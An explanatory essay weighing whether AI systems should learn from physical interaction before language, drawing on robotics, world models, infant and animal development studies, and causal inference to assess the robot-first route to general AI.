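# Physical experience before language as a route to general AI

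## What is being compared?

General AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a computer system that could do the full range of work people do, though people disagree about where that range ends. The most capable AI systems today are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learned mainly from written text, and their developers connected them to cameras, software tools and robots afterwards. Some researchers and companies think a system should first learn how the physical world behaves, either by moving around in it and handling things or from recordings of robots and people doing so, and only then learn language. They expect such a system to understand the world more reliably, and some expect this approach to lead to general AI sooner.

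That position combines several claims, and a few of its terms ("world model", "faster", "general") mean different things to different people.

### Predicting words and predicting movements

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A model, which is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, learns general patterns by predicting parts of a very large dataset. For a language model the dataset is text, and the part to predict is the next word (strictly the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). Take the sentence "She let go of the glass and it fell." The model receives everything up to "it" and assigns a probability to each word that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly, so that "fell" gets a higher probability next time. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist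 Agents*, writes the goal as learning the probability of a whole sequence, broken into a chain of such guesses:

$$P(w_1,w_2,w_3,\ldots)=P(w_1)\times P(w_2\mid w_1)\times P(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)\times\cdots$$

Here $w_1$ is the first word, $w_2$ the second, and the upright bar means "given". The formula has no terms for glasses or gravity, but text is full of accounts of what people did and what happened next, so a model that guesses well has probably picked up some regularities about the physical world. Large language models can also do in-context learning, which means performing a new task from examples in the input with no change to their parameters.

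The robot version works the same way. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controller from the company Physical Intelligence. The controller takes in images from several cameras, the current positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen", and predicts the next short run of movement commands. During training, the right answer is whatever the robot in the recording did next. In use, the robot often carries out only the first part of the run before the controller takes in new images and predicts again. Recordings like these, which pair sensor readings with the movements made, are physical interaction data. They can come from robots or from people wearing or holding sensors. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the robotics company Generalist scores its models by their error in predicting the next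 action, which makes the parallel with language almost exact.

The parallel is imperfect because a model that predicts the next movement has learned a policy, a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. It may have learned that a hand usually closes at this point without learning to predict what will happen to the glass if the hand closes too hard. A world model predicts such effects.

### Three things called a world model

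Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* traces the idea of a world model to a 1943 book by the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. Engineers now use the term much more loosely, and the survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition. The term has three common uses.

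Some people mean the internal representations of a language model. The usual example, which Zhu also cites, is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello that developed an internal representation of the board. Zhu cautions that ordinary language pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long periods of time.

Others use "world model" to mean a video generator. Google's Project Genie turns a picture or a line of text into a scene that a user can walk through. The argument for calling this a world model is that a video stays coherent only if the things in it behave consistently. But that consistency can be shallow. In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), World Labs, which builds such systems itself, describes a generated drone shot in which the buildings look flawless from above but fall apart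 if someone tries to drive through the city.

Roboticists tend to use "world model" to mean a predictor of the consequences of one's own actions. Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company in this area, describes a world model as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) uses a similar definition, which excludes models that only generate plausible video. A video generator can predict what glasses on tables usually do next, but a robot needs to predict what a particular glass will do if the robot pushes it from the left. Statisticians call the push an intervention, which means setting a variable by one's own action rather than observing the value it happens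 to take.

The argument for physical experience is mostly about this last kind of prediction. So the useful definition of a world model here is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, above all in response to an action. Zhu shows how it fits together with a policy. Write $H$ for everything the robot has seen and done so far, $G$ for its task, $A$ for its next action and $S$ for what its sensors register afterwards. Then

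$$P(A,S\mid H,G)=P(A\mid H,G)\times P(S\mid H,G,A)$$

The left side is the probability of an action and its result together. The first factor on the right is the policy, and the second is the world model. A world-action model is a robot model that learns both factors, predicting future video along with the robot's own movements. Part of its appeal is how much it can learn from each recording. The command to a robot arm may be only seven numbers (six for the position and orientation of the gripper, one for opening and closing it), while a camera image contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values or more.

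Grounding, which is related to this comparison and easily confused with it, is the connection between a word or symbol and the things, perceptions or actions it stands for. A dictionary defines "slippery" using other words, but someone who has dropped a wet glass can also connect the word to that experience. A language model may still know something about slipperiness. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cautions against assuming otherwise, since models can extract real physical regularities from descriptions, images and video. It treats as unresolved whether those regularities hold up when a machine has to act on them.

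### Orders of training

A developer who has text, images and physical interaction data can present them in several orders.

| Order | Pretraining data | What comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Text | More text |
| Text first, then images and robots | Mainly text | Images, tools, robot control |
| All together | Text, images, video and physical interaction data in one mixture | Practice on particular tasks |
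| Physical interaction first, then language | Physical interaction data | Large amounts of language |
| Physical interaction with almost no language | Physical interaction data | Short instructions at most |

Almost no frontier models are trained on text alone. Language models have trained on books, news articles and visual media, according to ABC News, so comparing "pure text" with "the real world" would leave out most frontier models. The relevant comparison is usually between the text-first route (pretraining mainly on text, with images, tools or robot control added later) and the robot-first route (pretraining on physical interaction data before, or instead of, large-scale text).

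π0.7 shows what text-first means in robotics. Its builders began with Gemma3, a vision-language model, or VLM, which is a model pretrained on images and text together. They attached a smaller module for generating movements and trained the combination on robot recordings, videos of people and material from the web. The result is a vision-language-action model, or VLA: a robot controller, usually built on a VLM, that turns images and an instruction into movements. About four billion of π0.7's roughly five billion parameters sit in the part that came from Gemma3. The reason for building this way is mundane. As *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) explains, language models can draw on extremely large datasets, and robot builders want the benefit. A VLA is also mainly a policy and not a world model, a point on which *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*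 (2026) is explicit, so success with one tells us only indirectly how well it predicts consequences.

The alternative is training from scratch, which means starting from random parameters instead of an already trained model. Ai and colleagues note that builders of general-purpose robot controllers sometimes do this but more often start from a VLM or a video generator. Generalist is the conspicuous exception, and says in *beyond world models* (2026) that about 99% of its GEN-1 model's parameters were trained from scratch. Controllers that start from a video generator fit neither label well, because the generator was trained on a great deal of motion with no record of the commands that produced it.

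Clean examples of physical interaction before language are hard to find, and the existing ones are small. *APT* (2026) applies the idea inside a single robot controller. The controller's movement module first trains on images and actions from half of the pretraining data, without language. A second stage adds instructions and uses the full dataset. *APT* claims that the controller then generalizes better across instructions. This does test the order of training, but only within one controller, and it measures how well a robot follows commands.

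### Faster by which measure, and to which destination?

"Faster" can mean taking less calendar time, needing less data, or using less compute (the arithmetic done in training). A system can easily be faster by one measure and slower by another. A robot-first system, for example, could need much less data than a language model and still take years longer to develop, because the text already exists, whereas one robot needs an hour to record an hour of experience.

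Google, not Physical Intelligence, paid for Gemma3's pretraining. The text-first route seems to need little compute if we count only the robot stage, but much more if we include pretraining, though the same pretraining also serves many other products.

Researchers often study these quantities with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of data, parameters or compute. A scaling law can show how quickly error falls with one kind of training. Researchers can't compare two kinds of training with scaling laws alone, because errors in predicting the next word and the next joint movement have different units.

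The routes may also differ in how well the resulting systems can ultimately generalize. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) assumes that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well a system can generalize in the physical world. Better architecture and more compute help a system reach that limit more efficiently but can't raise it. If so, a route could need less compute and still have a lower limit. The paper does not test this assumption, and it does not simply favour robot-first training. The team expects no fleet of robots to match the scale of the internet in the foreseeable future, so it proposes starting with internet data and finishing with a small amount of robot data.

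Generalist uses "faster" in yet another sense. It writes that a company with enough data can "move faster" by having complete control over its model. This claim is about the pace of engineering, and it assumes the company already has the data.

Which route reaches general AI first may depend on how the term is defined. Some people use it to mean a system that can do any cognitive work a person does at a computer, while others mean any human work, including manual work. In an invented example, a text-first laboratory has a system by 2030 that can do every office job. It can keep a restaurant's accounts, order the stock and write a staff manual that correctly explains how to carry glasses, but it can't carry a glass or do other manual work until 2038. A robot-first laboratory has a machine that clears tables in 2031 and can do both manual and office work by 2035. The monograph *Physical AI*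 uses a similar example to the glass, in which a system may explain properly how to pick one up and still be unable to judge its mass, grip it stably or notice that it has begun to slip.

The text-first laboratory won by five years if general AI means cognitive work at a computer, but the robot-first laboratory won by three if it means all human work. There is good reason to distrust a forecast that leaves the definition open, because it can be counted as correct whichever laboratory it picks.

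### Four claims that travel together

The mildest claim is that physical data helps. To test it, researchers would train two models that differ only in the physical data and compare them, preferably on situations that differ systematically from the training data (an out-of-distribution test). The claim also needs to specify which tasks the data helps with, since it might help a robot stack plates without helping a model prove theorems in algebra.

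A much stronger claim is that no system could become general without physical data. A single counterexample would refute it. How bold the claim is depends again on the definition of general AI. If general AI includes manual work, some experience of how motors affect objects is almost required by definition, although a simulator might supply part of it. If general AI means work at a computer, the claim is substantive and risky.

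The claim that physical experience must come first goes further than the claim that it is necessary, and people often move from one to the other without noticing. Even if every general system needs physical data, a language model that receives it late in training would meet that need. To show that order matters, researchers have to train similar models on the same data in different orders. Experiments that leave out one kind of data can't show this. In *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, Fang (2026) let an agent move at random through a tiny, empty grid world and trained a model to predict what each action would lead to. Afterwards, a simple classifier could read from the model's internal state which of four directions the agent was facing, with 64.7% accuracy. Guessing would give 25%, but an untrained network gave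 54.7%, so training added ten percentage points. Fang sees physically structured representations as the prerequisite for grounded language, which may be right, but the experiment never adds any language, so it can't show whether physical experience has to come first.

The claim that the robot-first route is quicker is largely independent of whether physical experience is necessary. Someone could accept that text-first training will eventually produce general AI and still expect the robot-first route to produce it sooner. Physical experience could also be necessary but very slow to gather, in which case the robot-first argument would be right about what intelligence requires, but general AI would take longer to arrive.

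## Why might bodily experience have to come before language?

Psychologists and roboticists developed the argument for putting the body first in the 1980s and 1990s, when the competing approach was to write programs that followed hand-written rules. Critics of language models now make the same argument with few changes. They argue that words get their meaning from something other than words, that perception and movement are the hard part of intelligence, that both evolved before language, and that babies learn in the same order. These claims are all at least partly true, but most of them show at best that physical experience is needed, not that it must come before language.

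### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad considered whether someone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. He thought a person who already spoke another language might just manage it, much as scholars decipher ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world. He thought it was impossible for someone learning a first language, because every definition would lead to more definitions and the learner would never find out what any of the words meant. Harnad put computer programs that manipulate symbols in the same position as the first-language learner, because their symbols have meaning only to the people who read them.

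Harnad's solution begins with the senses. A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the mind forms a copy of it, which Harnad calls an iconic representation. These copies are enough to tell two horses apart but not to recognise both as horses, because there are endlessly many horse shapes and they blend into the shapes of donkeys and mules. To recognise horses, the mind needs a detector that keeps only the features that distinguish them from whatever people might confuse with them. The word "horse" then names whatever sets off the detector. Once a learner has grounded some elementary words in this way, it can combine them to form others. Harnad's example is "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". Someone who had seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could recognise one at first sight from that description, so "zebra" gets its grounding from the two simpler words.

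This argument only partly supports the robot-first view, because it requires only elementary words to be connected directly to the senses. Harnad allows that some of the detectors may be innate and suggests that a neural network could learn the rest from copies of sensory input paired with feedback about their names. People train image classifiers in a similar way today, without a robot. Learning this way also means that names are already present while the categories are forming.

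Harnad writes that there is "only one viable route from sense to symbols: from the ground up". His argument for this concerns which words depend on others for their meaning, not the order in which they must be learned. Elementary words need grounding in sensory experience, and the words defined by them become grounded whenever the elementary ones do. Suppose a girl reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes a year before she first sees a horse. The sentence tells her very little at the time, but once she can recognise horses and stripes, she can pick out a zebra as well as a child who learned these things in the opposite order.

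Harnad anticipated the idea of finishing the symbol system first and connecting it to cameras later. He thought people who proposed this badly underestimated how hard it is to pick out the things that symbols refer to. This was a fair objection in 1990, when those symbol systems followed explicit rules and nobody had a good way to learn the connection. Developers now routinely attach an image network to a language model and train the two to work together. The result may be worse than grounding symbols from the start, but we can't determine that from Harnad's argument.

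### The hard part and the old part

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, arrived at a similar order through engineering. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) he objected to building vision, planning, language and other abilities separately and hoping to join them at the end. He built robots in layers instead. The lowest layer connected sensors to motors and stopped the robot from bumping into things. When that worked in a real room, Brooks added a layer that made the robot wander, and then one that made it head for distant places it detected. At every stage he had a complete robot that he could test in the world. A researcher who starts with reasoning has to guess what information perception will supply, and usually assumes it will be much tidier than it is.

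This is sensible advice for builders, but Brooks's early robots did very little learning, so they offer little evidence about the order in which a learner should receive its data. He also made a bolder argument from evolution, which took billions of years to get from single cells to animals that could move around and survive in a changing environment, and then reached language and expert knowledge comparatively quickly. Brooks inferred that those later abilities must be fairly simple once perception and action are in place. It's hard to say whether he was right, because nobody has yet built a machine that perceives and acts as well as an animal, but language models acquired fluent language without those abilities.

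Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon gave the best-known version of the argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but very difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Calculating pi is an extreme example of a task that is hard for people and easy for computers. William Shanks spent years in the nineteenth century calculating 707 digits, of which only the first 527 were correct, while a computer being tested in 1989 produced more than a billion. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) gives a newer example: GPT-4 passed the American bar exam, which most people could not, while billions of people get around and find food and shelter every day.

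Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Seeing and moving feel effortless because natural selection has worked on them for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly. If this is right, we should expect robots that see and move to be hard to build, but it doesn't follow that abstract thought depends on those older abilities. Moravec also believed that it does, and called reasoning a thin "veneer" that works only because so much unconscious sensorimotor knowledge supports it. If true, this stronger claim would be a reason to start with the body.

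But Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, made an exception for at least one kind of thinking, calculation, which he compared to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. People can calculate only by calming the water with intense concentration. It's much easier to make ripples in a shallow pan, which is how he saw an abacus or a computer. The question is then how much of human thought resembles arithmetic in this respect. A proof in algebra probably does, but working out how to get a sofa up a narrow staircase probably doesn't.

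Moravec's paradox is also an awkward argument for starting with robots as a faster route to general AI. If physical skill is the hardest part to build into machines, a robot-first developer begins with the slowest part of the job. Someone in a hurry could reasonably conclude that language should come first. The evolutionary sequence doesn't show that AI must develop in the same order either, because early animals had no text to learn from.

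### From "needed" to "first"

Most recent writers who want AI to have a body don't claim that bodily experience must come before language. Tan and Jaiswal argue that language leaves out too much. For example, "Pork belly can be eaten" omits the conditions that someone has cooked it and that the eater has no allergy or religious objection. A system planning a route has to know whether the ceiling is high enough and the floor will bear the weight. They conclude that AGI requires embodiment, by which they mean sensorimotor engagement with a physical *or virtual* environment. They add that most researchers won't believe a system is general until it has controlled a robot successfully for a long time in uncontrolled conditions. That may well be true, but it concerns what would persuade people, and a system could pass such a trial whether it had learned from bodily experience or language first.

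In *Position*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue that embodied AI is the necessary next step towards AGI, because an agent has to act and observe the results in order to understand causes. Yet they also suggest that language could come first, with pretraining on internet data to "kick-start" an AI before its embodied phase. They compare language models to the expectations a baby is born with. They also define embodiment so broadly that a network router counts if it senses traffic, adjusts what it does and learns from the outcome. Under that definition, their argument gives little reason to favor robots over other software that acts and learns.

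Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, comes closest to explaining why late grounding might be worse. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), he considers the sentence "The fridge is in the apple". People reject it because they know how big fridges and apples are. A text model could reject it by learning what amounts to a grammar rule that apples may go in fridges but fridges may not go in apples. It would need an enormous number of such rules, but it has an enormous amount of text to learn them from. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, however it does so. If such rules are easier to learn than a model of the world, the text model will probably learn the rules.

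A supporter of the robot-first route could extend this to argue that the order of training matters. A model that already handles sentences about fridges correctly has little error left to correct. When physical data arrives later, training may add a few robot skills alongside the old rules without rebuilding the model's knowledge of fridges around their size. I find this the most promising version of the claim, but it is a conjecture about how networks change during training. The opposite could also happen, because physical data produces errors that no rule of grammar can fix, such as a gripper closing on empty air, and those errors might force the rebuilding. A robot-first model could also learn its own shortcuts, such as associating a particular kitchen with a particular movement.

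Spiegel wants developers to treat embodiment and interaction as "primary", but he does not propose that robot experience come first. His suggested design uses one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around, which is closer to learning everything together.

Deepak Pathak, a Carnegie Mellon professor, argues that physical experience should come before language. In an interview with Kantrowitz, in *This Professor Has a Path Toward Human-Level AI. It Isn’t Through Language*, he describes a machine that first learns "sensory motor common sense" by finding its way around new environments. He says language makes sense only once the machine has mastered that foundation. Pathak co-founded Skild AI, which is building a general-purpose "brain" for robots, so he has a commercial interest in this being true. His robots first learn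 from their failures in simulation, then move to a physical machine. He gives two reasons for the order. Animals took this path, and the body does far more reasoning during a task than a person puts into words. The first reason depends on how far machines resemble animals and children. The second supports using physical data at some point, but not necessarily before language.

### What babies learn, and when

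According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Embodied Cognition*, researchers in this field hold that cognitive processes develop from an organism's real-time, goal-directed interaction with its environment. In *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), the psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser turned this idea into six lessons from babies for AI researchers: use several senses at once, develop in stages, rely on the physical world, explore, learn from other people, and learn a language.

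One experiment shows how babies can use touch to learn to interpret what they see. Nine-month-old babies can get a toy out of an opaque box with an opening in the side, but they do worse with a transparent box because they reach straight for the toy and hit the wall. Researchers gave some eight-month-olds transparent buckets to play with at home and gave others opaque ones, telling the parents only to leave the buckets among the toys. A month later, the babies who had played with transparent buckets quickly found the opening in a transparent box, while the others failed, as babies usually do. Handling the transparent buckets had taught the first group that a faint gleam can mean a solid surface.

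Smith and Gasser think the order of experience affects the final outcome. When experimenters open kittens' eyes earlier than normal, the kittens' sense of smell and their ability to coordinate it with sight develop abnormally. Disrupting the normal order of hearing and vision in owls impairs their ability to locate things with either sense. Some neural networks fail at a task when they receive all the data at once but succeed when easy examples come first.

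These studies are good evidence that order can matter, but none of them concerns the order of bodily experience and language. The animal studies change which sense comes first, and the network studies change whether easy or hard examples come first. One could use the network studies to argue for starting with simple sentences.

Human babies don't follow a strict body-first schedule. They can hear at birth but start reaching for objects only after three or four months. Smith and Gasser put the first understood word at around ten months, but Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley (2012) found that babies of six to nine months, many of whom can't crawl yet, already look towards a named food or body part. Parents also mix words with actions from the beginning. In a study that Smith and Gasser cite, one parent stretched out the word "pull" for as long as it took to pull the tape from a toy tape measure.

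Language then changes how children learn about objects. Children slowly learn names for balls, cups and other solid things, and then notice that things with the same name usually have the same shape. After that, they can hear a new name once and apply it correctly to other objects, and between 18 and 20 months most of them start adding four to nine words a day. Teaching children the connection between names and shapes speeds up their vocabulary growth. Smith and Gasser therefore recommend that an intelligent agent start in a physical, social *and linguistic* world. Of the training orders in the previous section, this is most like the one that mixes everything together and adds new kinds of movement along the way.

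### When part of the experience is missing

A more direct test is to look at animals and people who lack some part of normal bodily experience. The missing part differs across the cases below.

| Case | What is missing | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Kittens that others carry around | Control of what they see by walking | Vision, touch, small movements |
| Babies before they crawl | Moving around by themselves | Vision, touch, reaching, speech from others |
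| People blind from birth | Vision | Movement, touch, hearing, language |
| Children with severe muscle weakness | Walking, and often crawling | Vision, hearing, touch, some hand movement, language |

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens largely in the dark and put each pair into a round enclosure with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and could walk. A pivoting bar connected it to a gondola carrying the other, so the second kitten moved whenever the first did and saw much the same thing. In later tests, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when approaching a surface, blinked at an oncoming object and avoided an apparent drop under glass, while the carried kittens generally did not.

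The design separates self-movement from vision, since both kittens saw the same stripes. Paolo and colleagues take it to show that interaction is vital in shaping cognitive abilities. That reading is generous, because Held and Hein tested the use of vision to guide movement, not anything like reasoning. In their follow-up, the carried kittens behaved normally after two days of running free in a lighted room. Moving themselves late was enough, which counts against the view that the experience must come first. Self-movement may not even be necessary. Richard Walk and colleagues later found that kittens that couldn't walk around but watched moving toy cars also learned to avoid the drop, so part of the original difference may have come from how closely the kittens were paying attention.

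The evidence from human babies concerns crawling. In the A-not-B task, an experimenter hides a toy at place A several times and lets the baby find it, then hides it at place B in full view. Babies of eight to ten months tend to reach for A again. Individual babies stop making this mistake at about the time they start to move around by themselves, but both changes could simply come with age. Smith and Gasser therefore give most weight to studies in which babies who couldn't yet crawl used wheeled walkers, three or four months before they would normally have moved on their own. These babies began to search correctly sooner. Joseph Campos and colleagues (1992) found that babies with walker experience also became wary of heights earlier.

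So moving around probably helps babies learn about space earlier than they otherwise would. But these studies measure the timing of abilities that almost all children acquire, and the babies in both groups heard speech throughout, so the studies can't show what would happen if a learner received language first and movement afterwards.

Blind children lack sight but can still learn through movement. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman followed Kelli, a girl who had been blind from very early in life. When they asked her to "look up", she raised her hands, while blindfolded sighted children tilted their faces upwards. For Kelli, "look" meant exploring with her hands, and "touch" meant only making contact. She also understood that sighted people could see things from a distance, and that physical objects have colour but ideas do not.

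Marina Bedny and colleagues (2019) asked adults blind from birth to compare the meanings of verbs such as "peek", "stare", "sparkle" and "glow". Their judgments closely resembled those of sighted people, including on fine distinctions of duration and intensity. Judy Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021) found that blind and sighted adults reasoned in similar ways about why a particular thing has its colour, though they disagreed more often about which colour it has. Both groups expected two examples of the same natural kind to share a colour, but were less confident that two cars would.

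These results suggest that people can learn a lot about a kind of experience from language without having it themselves. A person blind from birth can't pick out a red apple by eye, so "red" fails Harnad's test of identification, but they can still connect the word to a lot of mostly correct knowledge. Vision evidently doesn't have to come before words about vision. The results can't show that language would be enough without any bodily experience, because blind children explore the world by touch, sound and movement. Smith and Gasser mention that blind children also develop spatial concepts comparable to those of sighted children.

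Severe motor impairment tests the robot-first argument more closely, since it limits movement itself. Cerebral palsy is a poor test because the injury is in the brain and may affect thinking directly. A better test is spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Children with its intermediate form can usually sit but never learn to walk. James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer (2002) gave a spatial search task to a dozen such children, aged about two and a half on average, and they did as well as healthy children. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues (2002) tested older children and adolescents with the disease and found average or slightly above-average intelligence. Jechil Sieratzki and Bencie Woll (2002) reported unusually early language in young children who couldn't walk.

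This is compatible with the walker studies. Crawling may be one good way to learn about space, and children who can't crawl may learn the same things by watching, reaching and being moved around. The studies of children with the disease show that, at least in humans, a child doesn't have to walk before it can acquire normal language and intelligence, but some smaller amount of self-movement may still be necessary. Studying children with the most severe form of the disease might help to settle this, but they are difficult to assess because standard tests require speech or pointing.

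The fact that children can do without vision, or without walking, doesn't show that they could do without both and every other kind of bodily experience. In Smith and Gasser's account, the senses overlap, so one can do the job of another. Removing a single source of experience may therefore have little effect because the others make up for it. No human being has ever learned language with no bodily experience at all, or learned language first and acquired a body afterwards. Children therefore provide almost no direct evidence about the order a text-first developer uses, in which language comes before bodily experience.

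### What evolution had already done

A child who can't walk still has a brain that evolution has shaped for seeing objects, following faces and learning from other people. A model trained from scratch may need physical experience to learn what a child partly inherits, so the success of children with motor impairment doesn't show that the model could do without that experience.

This reply is good, but it also weakens the case for raising a robot like a baby. If babies learn quickly because of what they inherit, then giving an untrained model a baby's experiences might produce something much less capable than a baby. Infants learned a useful lesson from the transparent buckets in a month because they could already see the buckets, were inclined to play with them and could connect what they felt with what they saw. It is unclear how much of these abilities and inclinations a learner can get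 from experience alone. A young child's eyes take in a great deal of data, as LeCun often points out, and researchers have begun training models on video from head cameras worn by infants.

Defenders of the text-first route can answer that pretraining does for a model what evolution did for the child. Paolo and colleagues suggest roughly this when they compare a language model to a newborn's inherited expectations. Working in a robot would then correspond to childhood. On this view, training on text first follows the biological order, and starting with a robot skips the stage that corresponds to evolution.

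The comparison between pretraining on text and evolution has a weakness, because evolution shaped brains through the success and failure of bodies long before there were words. Text comes from the newest part of human thought, which Moravec considered a veneer. If pretraining is to replace evolution, video or physical interaction data seems a more natural choice than books.

But evolution can't have passed on anything close to a complete record of that bodily experience. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each with four possible values, which comes to at most 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The five billion parameters of π0.7, the robot controller from the previous section, would take up ten gigabytes at two bytes each. So a child probably inherits something more like a plan for a brain that learns well than detailed knowledge of the world.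 Pretraining gives a model a great deal of detailed knowledge, along with whatever general habits of learning it picks up. Text may be a decent source of one of these and a poor source of the other.

The analogy can at least be tested. If text pretraining can do part of what evolution did, a robot that starts from a language model should need less practice than one that starts from random parameters. The advantage should also extend beyond following instructions to things people rarely write down, such as how firmly to hold a wet glass.

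## Does acting teach what reading and watching cannot?

The arguments from babies and evolution depend on how closely machines resemble animals, but the statistical argument for interaction applies to any learner. A system often can't tell what causes what by observation alone, however long it observes, but it often can if it changes one thing and registers the result. This is the best theoretical reason for having an AI system act, but it gives less support to robots, and much less to any particular order of training, than people tend to assume.

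### Slowing down on ice

Suppose the roads in a town are icy on half of all trips. Drivers slow down on 80% of icy trips and on 20% of dry ones. Slowing down always helps. It cuts the risk of a crash from 0.40 to 0.30 on ice and from 0.02 to 0.01 on dry roads. (These invented risks are far higher than real ones.) In 1,000 typical trips, this happens:

| Road | Slowed: trips | Slowed: crashes | Did not slow: trips | Did not slow: crashes |
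|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 400 | 120 | 100 | 40 |
| Dry | 100 | 1 | 400 | 8 |
| All | 500 | 121 | 500 | 48 |

If a town forced every driver to slow down on every trip, there would be 155 crashes, compared with 210 if nobody slowed down. But an observer who records only whether each driver slowed down and whether the car crashed will find a crash rate of 0.242 for those who slowed and 0.096 for the rest. Slowing down looks dangerous in these records because the drivers who do it are mostly on ice.

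The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. $P(Y\mid X)$ is the probability of Y in the cases where X happens to occur. $P(Y\mid do(X))$ is the probability of Y when someone sets X from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. In the example,

$$P(\text{crash}\mid \text{slow})=0.30\times 0.8+0.01\times 0.2=0.242$$

$$P(\text{crash}\mid do(\text{slow}))=0.30\times 0.5+0.01\times 0.5=0.155$$

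Both lines use the same risk for each kind of road and differ only in the weights. Roads were icy on 80% of the trips on which drivers chose to slow down, but on only half of all trips, and forcing people to slow down doesn't change how often roads are icy. Statisticians call ice a confounder because it affects both whether drivers slow down and whether they crash.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help. In a second town that never has ice, slowing down might itself cause crashes because other drivers run into the back of the car, yet the two crash rates could be exactly the same. An observer with only those two columns of data couldn't tell the towns apart even after a billion trips, but an experimenter who tossed a coin before each trip to decide whether the driver should slow down soon could. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues,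 2021) treats seeing, doing and imagining as three levels of causal knowledge, and proves more generally that data from seeing alone is almost always too little to answer every question about doing.

"Almost always" and "every" allow for exceptions. An observer who also recorded the state of the road could use the second formula to calculate 0.155 without touching a car. That observer would have to know to record ice, and know that nothing else confounded the figures. Wang, Richardson and Robins note in *Causal Inference* (2025) that causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those required for finding associations. A person who knows about roads can supply the assumptions that the data can't.

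Moving around in the world doesn't automatically produce the right kind of data either. If a self-driving car slows down whenever it detects ice, but its log leaves out the ice, the log will mislead in the same way. The coin toss works because it has nothing to do with the road. This matters for robot training because much physical interaction data records people guiding robots or wearing sensors, and people choose their movements for reasons that the recording may omit. A model trained on those recordings is observing someone else act. This is better than seeing no actions at all, but the model still can't choose actions at random itself.

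### What a capable agent must contain

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses a theorem to answer whether a machine needs to know about causes or whether a large enough collection of associations would do. For example, an insurer that prices each trip by its risk can normally rely on observed crash rates. It can charge more for trips on which drivers slow down without understanding why those drivers crash. If the town then makes slowing down compulsory, the old rate for slow drivers, 0.242, becomes much too high. To work out the new rate, 0.155, the insurer has to know how ice, speed and crashes are related.

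Richens and Everitt consider an agent that must cope with changes to any variable in its environment. The agent is told what has changed but gets no chance to practise. They prove that if its decisions remain the best possible under every such change, it must have learned a causal model of everything that influences the outcome. Their proof recovers that model from the agent's decisions alone, by gradually varying a mixture of changes and noting where the best decision switches. Each switching point gives information about the hidden probabilities, and enough of them determine which variables affect which, and how strongly. If the decisions fall slightly short of the best, the recovered model has an error that grows roughly in proportion to the shortfall.

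The theorem applies to agents that cope with changes to every variable around them, which hardly any real system does, though Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer changes to have a partial causal model. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a price, whereas a robot's decisions do affect it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dealt with agents that act repeatedly. Their agent receives goals made of several stages, such as reaching one state and then another. Let $n$ be the largest number of stages it can handle, and let $\delta$ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent, so that $\delta=0.5$ means it succeeds at least half as often. Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain result. From the agent's choices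 alone, one can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a gentle push moves a glass to the edge of a table half the time. An observer can estimate that probability by giving an agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. In simplified form, one goal might require the glass to reach the edge on at most 30 of 100 pushes, and the other on more than 30. The observer varies this threshold, and the point at which the agent switches goals indicates how often the push works. If the agent performs perfectly on goals of up to 51 stages, the estimate is within 0.10 of the true probability. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one has to handle goals of up to 101 stages to guarantee the same accuracy. So a policy that is good enough at long tasks contains a world model,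 even if its builders never trained it to predict anything.

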